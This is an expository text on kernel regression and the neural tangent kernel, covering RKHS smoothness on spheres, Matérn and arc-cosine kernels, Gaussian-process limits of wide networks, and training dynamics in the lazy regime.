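# Wide neural networks and kernel regression: the neural tangent kernel and the smoothness of its function space

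## Kernel regression, smoothness and wide networks

Kernel regression estimates a function from examples. It predicts the output at a new input by adding up contributions from the known examples, each scaled by how similar its input is to the new one. A fixed function of two inputs, called the kernel, measures that similarity. A neural network instead estimates a function by adjusting a large number of internal weights. When its layers are extremely wide and its weights barely move in training, the network computes almost the same function as kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. This connection turns some hard questions about networks into questions about kernel regression, which mathematicians understand far better. Most of the answers depend on smoothness, meaning which functions are simple under the kernel and how strongly it penalizes the rest.

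### Regression and neural networks

A regression problem starts from n examples (x_1, y_1), …, (x_n, y_n). Each x_i is a list of numbers, such as the floor area and age of a house, and y_i is the number to predict, such as its price. The usual model is y_i = g(x_i) + noise, with g unknown, and the aim is to find a function f that is close to g at inputs outside the examples. Infinitely many functions pass through the example points, and most of them predict poorly between those points. Every regression method therefore favors some functions over others, whether or not its user chose which.

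A fully connected neural network builds f in layers. The first layer multiplies the input by a matrix of weights and adds a vector of constants, the biases. Each entry of the result passes through a fixed nonlinear function φ, the activation function, and the next layer repeats the process on what comes out. Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026), in *Beyond ReLU*, write the network as

z^(1) = σ_w W^(1) x + σ_b b^(1)

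z^(j) = (σ_w/√m) W^(j) φ(z^(j−1)) + σ_b b^(j), for j = 2, …, L

with f(x) = z^(L). Here L counts the weight matrices, so L = 2 means one hidden layer. The width m is the number of entries, or neurons, in a hidden layer, and σ_w and σ_b set the scale of the weights and biases. The entries of each W start as independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A sum of m such random terms typically has size √m, so the factor 1/√m keeps the values inside the network at the same scale however wide it becomes.

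The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, φ(u) = max(0, u). If φ were linear, the layers would combine into a single linear map. With ReLU, one hidden layer and a single input coordinate, f is continuous and piecewise linear, with at most one bend per neuron. ReLU is continuous, but its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, and much of the later theory depends on this kink.

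Training adjusts the weights and biases, collected in a vector θ, to reduce the mean squared error R(θ) = (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_θ(x_i))². Gradient descent repeats the step θ_(t+1) = θ_t − η∇R(θ_t), where the gradient ∇R points in the direction of steepest increase and η is a small step size. As η shrinks to zero, the steps approach a smooth path that solves dθ/dt = −∇R(θ). This continuous version, called gradient flow, is easier to analyze because it has no step size. The equation has an explicit solution for kernel regression, but it is still hard to solve for a network because f_θ depends on θ in a complicated way.

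### Kernels and the functions they generate

A kernel is a symmetric function k(x, x') for which Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j) is nonnegative for any points x_i and numbers c_i. One example is the Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x'‖/h), which equals 1 when the two inputs are equal and falls towards zero as they move apart, over a distance scale set by the bandwidth h.

Every kernel generates a space of functions. Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, construct it in two steps. Write k(·, x_i) for the kernel with one input held at x_i; for the Laplace kernel this is a peak centred there. Take all finite sums f = Σ c_i k(·, x_i) and give each the squared norm

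‖f‖² = Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).

Adding the limits of all Cauchy sequences in this norm gives the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. It is called "reproducing" because the inner product of f with the peak at x equals the value of f at x, that is, ⟨f, k(·, x)⟩ = f(x). It follows that |f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ‖f − g‖ √k(x, x), so two functions that are close in the norm are close at every point. Functions that are close in mean square can still differ greatly at a point, since a tall spike can be thin enough to have almost no mean square. Each kernel has exactly one RKHS, and vice versa.

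For kernels like the Laplace kernel the norm acts as a measure of roughness as well as size. A function that swings sharply between nearby points needs large coefficients of opposite sign, and these drive the norm up. Kernel ridge regression uses this directly. It picks the function in the RKHS that minimises

Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² + λ‖f‖²,

where λ > 0 sets the price of roughness. The search runs over an infinite-dimensional space, but the representer theorem guarantees that the minimiser is a weighted sum Σ a_i k(·, x_i) of kernel functions centred at the training inputs. Let K be the n-by-n matrix with entries k(x_i, x_j). The objective becomes |y − Ka|² + λaᵀKa, its derivative vanishes at a = (K + λI)^(−1) y, and the prediction is

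f(x) = k(x, X)(K + λI)^(−1) y,

with k(x, X) the row of similarities between x and the training inputs. For a single example and the Laplace kernel this is y_1 exp(−‖x − x_1‖/h)/(1 + λ), a peak at x_1 that stops short of y_1 by the factor 1 + λ.

As λ goes to zero, the peak reaches y_1. In general, when K is invertible, the formula tends to k(x, X)K^(−1)y, which passes through every example. Among all functions in the RKHS that do so, it has the smallest norm. Statisticians call this limit ridgeless regression.

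Training time can play the part of λ. Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023), in *Mind the spikes*, follow gradient flow inside the RKHS, starting from f = 0 and reducing the mean squared error. The coefficients obey da/dt = (2/n)(y − Ka), and solving this gives

f_t(x) = k(x, X)(I − e^(−2tK/n))K^(−1) y.

At t = 0 this function is zero, and as t grows it approaches the ridgeless interpolant. Its norm rises steadily with t, so stopping early limits roughness much as a positive λ does. The remaining training error is e^(−2tK/n) y, which shrinks fast along eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues and slowly along the others. With the neural tangent kernel in place of k, the same formula describes an infinitely wide network during training, once one subtracts the random function that the network computes at the start.

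Ridge regression also has a probabilistic interpretation. A Gaussian process is a random function whose values at any finite set of points follow a joint normal distribution, and its covariance function is a kernel. If g is drawn from a Gaussian process with mean zero and covariance k, and the noise is normal with variance λ, then the expected value of g(x) given the data is the ridge formula above, as Kanagawa and colleagues explain. The draws are rougher than the RKHS functions. If the RKHS is infinite-dimensional, a draw lies outside it with probability one. An untrained wide network is approximately a draw from a Gaussian process, so its initial output can be rougher than any function in the RKHS of its covariance kernel.

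### Smoothness in terms of frequencies

An RKHS norm is an abstract object until one can compare it with something familiar. The standard yardstick is the scale of Sobolev spaces, which sorts functions by how many derivatives they have. It is easiest to see on the circle, where any reasonable function is a sum of waves, f(θ) = Σ f_l e^(ilθ), over whole-number frequencies l. Differentiating multiplies the coefficient f_l by il. The mean square of the derivative is therefore Σ l²|f_l|², and each further derivative adds another factor l². The Sobolev space H^r contains the functions for which

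‖f‖² = Σ (1 + l²)^r |f_l|²

is finite. Nothing in this formula requires r to be a whole number, so it makes sense to speak of one and a half derivatives.

A square wave that is −1 on one half of the circle and +1 on the other has Fourier coefficients of size 2/(π|l|) at odd frequencies and zero at even ones. Each odd frequency contributes at least 4/π² to the H^1 sum, so the sum diverges and the square wave lies outside H^1. The triangle wave f(θ) = |θ|, for θ between −π and π, has coefficients of size 2/(πl²) at odd frequencies. These shrink faster by one power of |l|, so the H^1 sum converges and the triangle wave lies in H^1. For this wave, Σ l²|f_l|² equals 1, the mean square of the slope, which is ±1 except at the corners. The square wave belongs to H^r only for r < 1/2, and the triangle wave only for r < 3/2.

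The value 1/2 is also the threshold above which the Sobolev space H^r on the circle is an RKHS. In an RKHS, the norm must control a function's value at every point. That value is at most Σ|f_l|, which by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is at most the H^r norm times the square root of Σ(1 + l²)^(−r). This last sum is finite only when r > 1/2. When r ≤ 1/2, H^r contains unbounded functions, so it has no reproducing kernel.

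Spheres of higher dimension work in the same way, with spherical harmonics in place of sines and cosines. S^d denotes the unit vectors in d + 1 coordinates, so S^1 is the circle and S^2 the surface of a ball. Many papers write S^(d−1) and let d count the coordinates, so d is one larger in their formulas than here. The harmonics come in degrees l = 0, 1, 2, …, which play the role of frequency. The circle has two harmonics for each positive degree, S^2 has 2l + 1 for degree l, and on S^d the number grows like l^(d−1). Hubbert, Porcu and colleagues (2022), in *Sobolev Spaces, Kernels and Discrepancies over Hyperspheres*, define H^r on S^d by the squared norm Σ (1 + l)^(2r) |f_(l,i)|², where f_(l,i) is the coefficient of the i-th harmonic Y_(l,i) of degree l. On the circle this agrees with the earlier norm up to constant factors.

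The kernels of fully connected networks with normally distributed initial weights are rotation-invariant on the sphere: k(x, x') depends only on the angle between x and x'. All rotation-invariant kernels share the same expansion,

k(x, x') = Σ_l μ_l Σ_i Y_(l,i)(x) Y_(l,i)(x'),

and differ only in the eigenvalues μ_l. Integrating a harmonic of degree l against the kernel multiplies it by μ_l. The RKHS norm becomes

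‖f‖² = Σ_l Σ_i |f_(l,i)|² / μ_l,

so a small eigenvalue makes its frequency expensive. Compare this with the Sobolev norm, where (1 + l)^(2r) stands in the place of 1/μ_l. The two norms agree up to constant factors exactly when μ_l falls like l^(−2r). Haas and colleagues and Holzmüller and Schölpple both state the result as a lemma: for r > d/2, the RKHS of a rotation-invariant kernel on S^d is equivalent to H^r if and only if there are positive constants c and C with

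c(l + 1)^(−2r) ≤ μ_l ≤ C(l + 1)^(−2r) for every l ≥ 0.

The lower bound must hold at every degree, since a single zero eigenvalue removes all harmonics of that degree from the space. The condition r > d/2 generalises the threshold of 1/2 on the circle. There are about l^(d−1) harmonics of degree l, so the sum that controls point values behaves like Σ l^(d−1−2r), which converges only for r > d/2.

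Papers report eigenvalue decay in two ways. Some give the eigenvalue μ_l for each degree l, which falls like l^(−2r). Others list the eigenvalues in descending order, with one entry per harmonic. There are roughly l^d harmonics up to degree l, so the i-th entry falls like i^(−2r/d). The two exponents differ by a factor of d but describe the same space.

### Matérn kernels and the half order

The Matérn kernels form a family with an adjustable smoothness ν > 0. With δ = ‖x − x'‖ and u = √(2ν) δ/h, the general member is

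k_ν(x, x') = (2^(1−ν)/Γ(ν)) u^ν B_ν(u),

where Γ is the gamma function and B_ν the modified Bessel function of the second kind. When ν is half an odd number the formula reduces to an exponential times a polynomial. The case ν = 1/2 is the Laplace kernel, and as ν goes to infinity the family tends to the Gaussian kernel.

| ν | Kernel as a function of distance δ | Eigenvalues on S^d | RKHS on S^d | RKHS on the circle |
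|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | exp(−δ/h) | l^(−(d+1)) | H^((d+1)/2) | H^1 |
| 3/2 | (1 + √3 δ/h) exp(−√3 δ/h) | l^(−(d+3)) | H^((d+3)/2) | H^2 |
| 5/2 | (1 + √5 δ/h + 5δ²/(3h²)) exp(−√5 δ/h) | l^(−(d+5)) | H^((d+5)/2) | H^3 |
| ∞ (Gaussian) | exp(−δ²/(2h²)) | faster than any power | inside every H^r | inside every H^r |

The orders in the fourth column all equal d/2 + ν. In flat space with D dimensions, the Fourier transform of a Matérn kernel falls like |ω|^(−(2ν+D)) at high frequency ω, and the RKHS has Sobolev order ν + D/2. Kanagawa and colleagues state this for whole-number orders using weak derivatives, which are defined through integration by parts and exist even for functions with isolated corners. *Multilevel Gaussian Processes with Applications to Inverse Problems* (2026) gives the same order on a bounded region for every ν > 0. On the whole of flat space, according to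 *Unified Native Spaces in Kernel Methods* (2025), the usual Sobolev inner product of order ν + D/2 equals the RKHS inner product of a Matérn kernel with a suitable length scale.

The sphere S^d sits in a flat space of d + 1 dimensions, so the order in the surrounding space is ν + (d+1)/2. Restricting functions to the sphere costs half an order. A flat version of the argument shows why. Cut D-dimensional space with a flat sheet of dimension D − 1. The kernel depends only on distance, so its formula does not change on the sheet, but its Fourier transform there comes from integrating over the frequency t perpendicular to the sheet:

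∫ (1 + |ω|² + t²)^(−(ν + D/2)) dt = constant × (1 + |ω|²)^(−(ν + (D−1)/2)).

The Sobolev order is the exponent of 1 + |ω|², up to sign, and it has dropped by one half. Hubbert and colleagues do the calculation on the sphere itself. They start with the exponent ν + (d+1)/2 from the surrounding space and find that the total weight of degree l falls like l^(−(1+2ν)). Dividing this weight among the degree's roughly l^(d−1) harmonics gives eigenvalues that fall like l^(−(d+2ν)), and the lemma above then gives H^(d/2+ν).

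The smoothness order can be checked on the circle, where two points separated by an angle θ are 2|sin(θ/2)| apart and the Laplace kernel becomes exp(−2|sin(θ/2)|/h). As a function of θ, this kernel has a corner at zero, like the triangle wave, so its Fourier coefficients fall like 1/l². This matches l^(−2r) with r = 1, in agreement with d/2 + ν = 1/2 + 1/2. The uncorrected order, 3/2, would wrongly exclude functions with a corner, such as the triangle wave, which lies outside H^(3/2).

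Some papers overlook this. *Uniform Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Vakili, Bromberg and colleagues, 2021) shows that certain neural tangent kernels and Matérn kernels have equivalent function spaces on the sphere. A remark in the paper then uses the flat-space formula to convert this result to Sobolev orders. In the notation used here, this gives the ReLU kernel order d/2 + 1, but the paper's own eigenvalue decay implies (d+1)/2. The mistake does not affect the paper's error bounds, which rest on the eigenvalues.

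In the corrected formula for the sphere, ν is the amount by which the order exceeds the threshold d/2. The Laplace kernel is rough because its order exceeds the threshold by only 1/2. But the threshold rises with dimension, so functions in the Laplace space need more derivatives as the dimension grows. For inputs on S^9, which have ten coordinates, the space is H^5, and a function needs five square-integrable derivatives to belong to it.

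### Equivalent spaces, different predictions

Two RKHSs are equivalent when they contain the same functions and their norms agree up to constant factors, which can be large. Laplace kernels of every bandwidth h have equivalent spaces on S^d, but their ridgeless fits can be very different. With a very small h, the fit has narrow spikes at the training points and is close to zero everywhere else, while with a larger h it interpolates between neighbouring points.

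Ridge regression shows the effect at each frequency. If the data cover the sphere so densely that the sum over examples becomes an integral, the fit minimises ∫(g − f)² + λ‖f‖². Each harmonic can then be fitted separately, and its true coefficient is multiplied by μ_l/(μ_l + λ). With λ = 0.01, a kernel with μ_l = 0.01 keeps half of the coefficient at that frequency, and a kernel with μ_l = 0.001 keeps about 9 per cent. Two kernels whose eigenvalues differ by a factor of ten, even at every frequency, still have the same function space. They also share rates, such as the power of n at which the best achievable error falls, because constant factors do not change an exponent.

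The Laplace kernel and the ReLU neural tangent kernel have equivalent function spaces on the sphere, and Lencevičius (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Laplace and Neural Tangent Kernels*, tested how closely the kernels match in practice. Lencevičius scaled both kernels to equal 1 at identical inputs and used a network with three weight layers. With a Laplace bandwidth of about 1.815, the kernels agreed almost perfectly at one pair of points on S^2 but differed by 0.098 at a second pair. Tuning the network's bias parameter along with the bandwidth cut the gap at the second pair to about 0.00002 but raised it at the first from almost nothing to about 0.0013. The kernels can therefore nearly agree at both pairs, but only when the parameters are chosen to match them.

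## From random networks to the neural tangent kernel, 1994 to 2018

Before training, a network's weights are random numbers, so the function it computes is random too. In 1994 Radford Neal, a statistician then at the University of Toronto, showed that this random function approaches a Gaussian process as a single hidden layer becomes infinitely wide. Neal worked in Bayesian statistics, which starts from a probability distribution over unknown quantities and updates it with data. A distribution over weights is hard to interpret, but in the infinite-width limit it becomes a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that statisticians already knew how to use. The neural tangent kernel, introduced in 2018, uses the same limit to describe training.

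### The Gaussian limit

Take a network with one hidden layer and, to keep the formulas short, no biases:

f(x) = (1/√m) Σ_j v_j φ(w_j·x).

Neuron j has incoming weights w_j and an outgoing weight v_j, all independent and standard normal. At a fixed input x, f(x) is a sum of m independent terms with the same distribution, mean zero and finite variance, divided by √m. By the central limit theorem, f(x) is approximately normal when m is large, whatever the distribution of each term. For several inputs x_1, …, x_k, neuron j's contributions form a vector with entries v_j φ(w_j·x_1), …, v_j φ(w_j·x_k). The vectors of different neurons are independent, so by the multivariate central limit theorem f(x_1), …, f(x_k) are jointly normal in the limit, which is the defining property of a Gaussian process.

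The entries within one neuron's vector do depend on each other, because the same w_j acts on every input. This dependence determines the covariance:

E[f(x)f(x')] = (1/m) Σ_i Σ_j E[v_i v_j] E[φ(w_i·x)φ(w_j·x')] = E_w[φ(w·x)φ(w·x')].

The double sum reduces to a single sum because E[v_i v_j] is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise. The expectation on the right is the neural network Gaussian process (NNGP) kernel. It is large when a randomly drawn neuron tends to have similar outputs for the two inputs.

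According to *Posterior Inference on Shallow Infinitely Wide Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023), Neal's version of the limit assumes a bounded activation and independent output weights whose common variance shrinks like 1/m. The output weights must have finite variance but need not be normally distributed. Williams pointed out in *Computing with infinite networks* (1996) that independence between neurons also matters. If the variance of the output weights is random and shared by all neurons, the terms in the sum are no longer independent and the central limit theorem does not apply.

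Neal showed that a limiting process exists but gave no formula for its covariance. Williams derived the first such formulas, including one for the error function, an S-shaped activation similar to tanh. For unit-length inputs and standard normal weights without biases, that formula reduces to (2/π) arcsin(2u/3), where u = x·x' is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. With an explicit covariance, predicting with an infinite network means solving the linear system of kernel regression, which takes time proportional to n³ for n examples, whereas a large finite Bayesian network required slow random simulation. In Williams's experiments on data with one input coordinate, finite networks typically needed hundreds of hidden neurons to predict as well as the infinite one, although ten were enough for some datasets.

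Deeper networks need one more step, because neurons in the second hidden layer all take their inputs from the same random first layer and are therefore not independent. *Random Neural Networks in the Infinite Width Limit as Gaussian Processes* (2021) explains how the limit removes this dependence. If the first hidden layer is held fixed, the values that enter the second layer's activations are independent across neurons, with a covariance that averages φ(z_j(x))φ(z_j(x')) over the m neurons of the first layer. That average is random, but it converges to its expected value as m grows, by the law of large numbers. This removes the only randomness that the second-layer neurons shared, and the same argument then applies to the next layer. The biases must be normally distributed for the limit to be Gaussian, since adding a single non-normal bias to a normal sum gives a non-normal result at any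 width.

In the notation for the network with biases, the covariance therefore obeys a recursion:

Σ^(1)(x, x') = σ_w² x·x' + σ_b²

Σ^(j+1)(x, x') = σ_w² E[φ(g(x))φ(g(x'))] + σ_b²,

where g is a Gaussian process with covariance Σ^(j). The NNGP kernel of a network with L weight layers is Σ^(L). Computing it takes one two-dimensional normal expectation per layer, since only the values g(x) and g(x') enter.

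### Arc-cosine kernels

For unit-length inputs and a standard normal w, the numbers w·x and w·x' are normal with variance 1 and correlation u. The NNGP kernel of a network with one hidden layer and no biases is then a function κ(u) of the cosine similarity alone. In 2009 Cho and Saul, in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out this function for activations of the form max(0, z)^n, where n = 0 means a step and n = 1 means ReLU. They included a factor of 2 in the kernel, which amounts to multiplying the activation by √2. On the sphere, the two most important cases are

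κ0(u) = 1 − arccos(u)/π (step)

κ1(u) = [u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²)]/π (ReLU).

The step formula has a short geometric proof. The product of two step functions is 1 when w·x and w·x' are both positive and 0 otherwise. If the inputs are an angle θ apart, the directions w that make both products positive form a wedge of angle π − θ. A random w falls in this wedge with probability (π − θ)/(2π), and doubling that gives κ0. At u = 0.5 the angle is π/3, so κ0 = 2/3, or 0.667. The ReLU formula gives κ1(0.5) = 1/3 + √3/(2π), or 0.609. The factor of 2 ensures that κ0(1) = κ1(1) = 1. All the worked numbers below use this factor and are for a network with σ_w = 1, σ_b = 0 and activation φ(z) = √2 max(0, z).

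Cho and Saul tried these kernels in support vector machines, which are classifiers built from a kernel. One task was to decide whether a rectangle in a 28-by-28-pixel image was wider than it was tall. The best arc-cosine kernel made errors on 22.36 per cent of the test images, against 24.04 per cent for a Gaussian kernel and 22.50 per cent for a deep belief network, a type of deep network then in use. The other task was to decide whether a white region was convex, and the error rates, in the same order, were 17.15, 19.13 and 18.63 per cent. The best arc-cosine kernels were picked by their results on the test set, which biases their error rates downward, and the worst kernels in the family did less well than both rivals. Even so, the best arc-cosine kernels came close to the deep networks of the time, with no bandwidth to tune.

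### Hermite coefficients and depth

Other activations need a different method, which Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, supplied. They expand the activation in normalised Hermite polynomials h_0, h_1, h_2, …. The first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2, and the whole sequence is orthonormal when z is standard normal. For two standard normal variables a and b with correlation u, the expectation of h_i(a)h_k(b) is u^i if i = k and zero otherwise. Writing φ = Σ a_i h_i and multiplying out E[φ(a)φ(b)] therefore leaves only the matching terms:

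κ(u) = Σ_i a_i² u^i.

All the coefficients are nonnegative because they are squares. Schoenberg proved that a power series of this kind is a valid kernel on spheres of every dimension. Conversely, given any convergent series with nonnegative coefficients, we can take the square roots of the coefficients to get an activation whose network has that kernel. A suitably scaled exponential activation gives the Gaussian kernel on the sphere.

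For ReLU the series begins 1/π + u/2 + u²/(2π) + u⁴/(24π) + u⁶/(80π), with no odd powers after u. The coefficients add up to κ1(1) = 1, and the first three make up about 0.977 of that. At u = 0.5 the first three terms give 0.608, close to the exact 0.609, so most of the kernel's value comes from a quadratic polynomial. The small coefficients at high powers still affect smoothness, because their rate of decay determines how sharply the kernel can vary near u = 1.

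Daniely and colleagues also show that differentiating an activation's kernel gives the kernel of the activation's derivative. The derivative of ReLU is the step function, so κ1' = κ0. Integrating κ0 from −1 to u confirms this by giving the formula for κ1. The relation is useful later because training the weights inside a network involves the derivative of φ.

For a deep ReLU network without biases, the recursion for Σ applies κ1 to the previous layer's result. Three weight layers give κ1(κ1(u)), and L weight layers give L − 1 applications of κ1. Starting from u = 0.5, the values are 0.609, 0.684 and 0.738 for two, three and four weight layers, and they keep rising towards 1. The curve κ1 is convex and tangent to the line κ = u at u = 1, so it lies above that line everywhere else, and each further layer increases the similarity of any two distinct inputs. Daniely and colleagues prove more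 generally that, for every normalised activation except the identity and its negative, the composed kernel tends to a constant at all u between −1 and 1. An extremely deep NNGP kernel is therefore almost useless for distinguishing inputs.

They also give a width that is enough to bring a random network close to this limit. For ReLU, a width proportional to L² log(L/δ)/ε² suffices to bring the finite network's kernel within ε of its limit at a given pair of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ, provided that ε is at most of order 1/L. Halving ε makes this width about four times larger. For bounded smooth activations, the width given by their bound grows exponentially with depth.

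These results about random networks also describe training only the last layer. With the other layers frozen, the network is a linear combination of fixed random functions φ(z_j(x))/√m with trainable coefficients. The inner product of these functions at two inputs tends to the NNGP kernel, so training the last layer of a very wide network is kernel regression with that kernel. In a real network, training also changes the inner layers, whose weights enter f through the nonlinear φ.

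### Gradient flow on outputs

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, treated the training of all layers together. Their starting point is the chain rule, and it holds for a network of any width. They use half the mean squared error,

C(θ) = (1/(2n)) Σ_i (f_θ(x_i) − y_i)²,

so that a factor of 2 disappears from the later formulas. Compared with R(θ), this only slows the clock by half. Let r_i = f_t(x_i) − y_i be the error on example i at time t. Gradient flow moves the weights according to

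dθ/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i r_i ∇f_t(x_i),

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to all the weights and biases. As the weights move, the output at any input x changes at the rate ∇f_t(x)·dθ/dt. Substituting the first equation gives

df_t(x)/dt = −(1/n) Σ_i Θ_t(x, x_i) r_i, with Θ_t(x, x') = ∇f_t(x)·∇f_t(x').

The function Θ_t is the empirical neural tangent kernel. It is a kernel because it is an inner product of two gradient vectors, one for each input. If the prediction at x_i is too high, r_i is positive, and gradient flow changes the weights in a direction that lowers the prediction. The same change lowers the prediction at x by an amount proportional to Θ_t(x, x_i), so predictions at inputs with similar gradients change together.

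Weights no longer appear in this equation except inside Θ_t. Jacot and colleagues call the result kernel gradient descent, and it has an advantage over descent on weights. As a function of the weights, the cost is usually not convex and may have many stationary points. As a function of the outputs, the squared error is a simple convex bowl. With K_t the n-by-n matrix of values Θ_t(x_i, x_j), the cost changes at the rate

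dC/dt = −(1/n²) rᵀK_t r,

which is never positive. If the smallest eigenvalue of K_t stays above some positive constant, the training error goes to zero.

If Θ_t were a fixed kernel, this would be the same flow that produced the explicit solution for kernel regression. But in a finite network, Θ_t depends on the random initial weights and changes as the weights change. Jacot and colleagues proved that at infinite width, Θ_t is deterministic and stays constant during training.

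### The kernel at infinite width

The case of one hidden layer takes only a few lines. The derivative of f(x) with respect to the outgoing weight v_j is φ(w_j·x)/√m. Its derivative with respect to the incoming weights w_j is v_j φ'(w_j·x) x/√m. Adding up the products for two inputs gives

Θ_0(x, x') = (1/m) Σ_j φ(w_j·x)φ(w_j·x') + (x·x') (1/m) Σ_j v_j² φ'(w_j·x)φ'(w_j·x').

Both sums are averages over independent neurons, so the law of large numbers applies to each. The average over outgoing weights tends to the NNGP kernel. In the average over incoming weights, v_j² has mean 1 and is independent of w_j, so the limit is (x·x') E_w[φ'(w·x)φ'(w·x')]. For ReLU on the sphere, the sum of the two limits is

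Θ(u) = κ1(u) + u κ0(u).

Two very wide networks with different random weights start with almost the same tangent kernel, although they compute quite different functions.

Adding a layer works the same way. Let z_j(x) be the value entering neuron j of the last hidden layer, and let v_j be that neuron's weight in the output. Each z_j is itself the output of a network with L weight layers. The derivative of f(x) with respect to a weight p below the output layer is

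∂f(x)/∂p = (σ_w/√m) Σ_j v_j φ'(z_j(x)) ∂z_j(x)/∂p.

When one multiplies these derivatives for x and x' and sums over p, products of the form ∇z_j(x)·∇z_k(x') appear. For j = k the product is the tangent kernel of the smaller network, which tends to Θ^(L). For j ≠ k it tends to zero, because the two neurons become unrelated at infinite width. What remains is Θ^(L) times an average of v_j² φ'(z_j(x))φ'(z_j(x')), and this average also settles at its expected value. The output layer adds its own NNGP term as before. The result is the recursion of Jacot and colleagues:

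Θ^(1) = Σ^(1)

Θ^(L+1) = Θ^(L)·Σ̇^(L+1) + Σ^(L+1)

Σ̇^(L+1)(x, x') = σ_w² E[φ'(g(x))φ'(g(x'))], with g a Gaussian process of covariance Σ^(L).

The term Σ^(L+1) comes from training the output layer. The product Θ^(L)·Σ̇^(L+1) comes from training all the layers below it, and the factor Σ̇^(L+1) appears because their derivatives pass through the last activation.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) writes this recursion for ReLU using only κ0 and κ1. At each step, applying κ1 to Σ^(j) gives Σ^(j+1), and applying κ0 to it gives Σ̇^(j+1). At u = 0.5, the two-layer kernel is 0.609 + 0.5 × 0.667 = 0.942. For three layers, κ0(0.609) = 0.708 and κ1(0.609) = 0.684, so the kernel is 0.942 × 0.708 + 0.684 ≈ 1.351. One more step gives the last row of this table.

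| Weight layers L | NNGP kernel at u = 0.5 | NTK at u = 0.5 | NTK at u = 1 | Ratio of the NTK values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.609 | 0.942 | 2 | 0.471 |
| 3 | 0.684 | 1.351 | 3 | 0.450 |
| 4 | 0.738 | 1.738 | 4 | 0.434 |

At identical inputs, every weight layer contributes exactly 1, so the kernel equals L. At u = 0.5 in the three-layer network, the output layer contributes 0.684, the middle layer 0.609 × 0.708 = 0.431, and the first layer 0.5 × 0.667 × 0.708 = 0.236. The terms for lower layers contain more factors of κ0, each below 1, so the tangent kernel divided by its value at identical inputs falls with depth at u = 0.5, while the NNGP kernel rises.

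The convergence at initialisation holds for any activation with a bounded slope, including ReLU. For training, Jacot and colleagues prove that Θ_t stays at its limit throughout any fixed time interval [0, T]. Individual weights and neuron outputs move by amounts that shrink like 1/√m, but there are so many of them that their combined effect on f does not shrink. Huang and Deng (2027), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, call this regime "lazy" because the features inside the network hardly change.

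The 2018 proof has two limitations. It sends the layer widths to infinity one after another, starting with the first hidden layer, whereas all the layers of a real network have finite widths. The part about training also assumes that the activation has a bounded second derivative, which ReLU lacks because its slope jumps at zero. Jacot and colleagues thought this assumption made the proof easier but wasn't essential, and they used ReLU in all their experiments.

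### Training one mode at a time

With a constant kernel, the training equation for squared error becomes linear. Let K be the matrix of values Θ(x_i, x_j) and r_t the vector of training errors. Then dr_t/dt = −(1/n)K r_t. The matrix K/n is symmetric, so it has orthonormal eigenvectors e_1, …, e_n with eigenvalues λ_1, …, λ_n, and the solution is

r_t = Σ_i exp(−tλ_i)(e_i·r_0) e_i.

Each component of the error decays at its own rate without affecting the others.

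For a two-layer ReLU network and two training inputs with cosine similarity 0.5, the kernel matrix K has 2 on the diagonal and 0.942 off it. The eigenvalues of K/n are (2 + 0.942)/2 = 1.471 for the average of the two errors and (2 − 0.942)/2 = 0.529 for their difference. The error halves by t = 0.47 if both predictions start too low by the same amount, but only by t = 1.31 if one starts too low and the other equally too high. Raising both predictions together is faster because a change of weights that raises one also tends to raise the other. In larger datasets, the components of the error that shrink slowly usually vary quickly between neighbouring inputs, and the kernel's eigenvalues determine how slowly they shrink.

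Jacot and colleagues took this as an argument for early stopping. The components with large eigenvalues tend to carry the main pattern in the data, and those with small eigenvalues are often mostly noise. If training stops before the network fits the components with small eigenvalues, it learns most of the pattern and little of the noise. The argument depends on the target, because early stopping also leaves a real pattern unlearned if that pattern lies in a component with a small eigenvalue.

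The outputs away from the training inputs follow from the same equation. Integrating it over time gives

f_t(x) = f_0(x) + Θ(x, X)K^(−1)(I − e^(−tK/n))(y − f_0(X)),

where Θ(x, X) is the row of kernel values between x and the training inputs, and f_0(X) is the vector of initial outputs on them. As t goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the formula splits into two parts:

f_∞(x) = Θ(x, X)K^(−1)y + [f_0(x) − Θ(x, X)K^(−1)f_0(X)].

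The term containing y is ridgeless kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel. The bracketed term is the network's random initial function minus the ridgeless fit to that function's values at the training inputs. This term is zero at every training input, so the trained network fits the data exactly. Elsewhere, part of the initial function remains, however long training lasts.

These formulas require K to be invertible. Jacot and colleagues prove that K is invertible for any set of distinct inputs on the sphere, provided that the activation is not a polynomial, the network has at least one hidden layer and its biases have positive scale. The biases matter in their proof, which relies on the kernel's power series having infinitely many even and infinitely many odd terms. Without biases, the two-layer ReLU kernel has only one odd term, the linear term in u, so K is singular for some training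 sets.

### Wide networks as linear models

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, reached the same solution by following the weights. They replace the network by its first-order approximation around the initial weights θ_0,

f_lin(x) = f_0(x) + ∇f_0(x)·(θ − θ_0).

This model is linear in the weights but generally not in the input x, since ∇f_0(x) is a complicated function of x. Its tangent kernel is constant because the gradient of f_lin never changes. Gradient flow on f_lin therefore has an explicit solution for both the weights and the outputs at every width. Lee and colleagues prove that, when the learning rate is below a threshold, a sufficiently wide network stays within a distance of order 1/√m of its linear approximation during gradient descent. Their result also covers networks in the standard parameterisation, where the factor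 1/√m is part of the size of the initial weights. Switching between the two conventions only rescales the learning rate by an amount that depends on the width.

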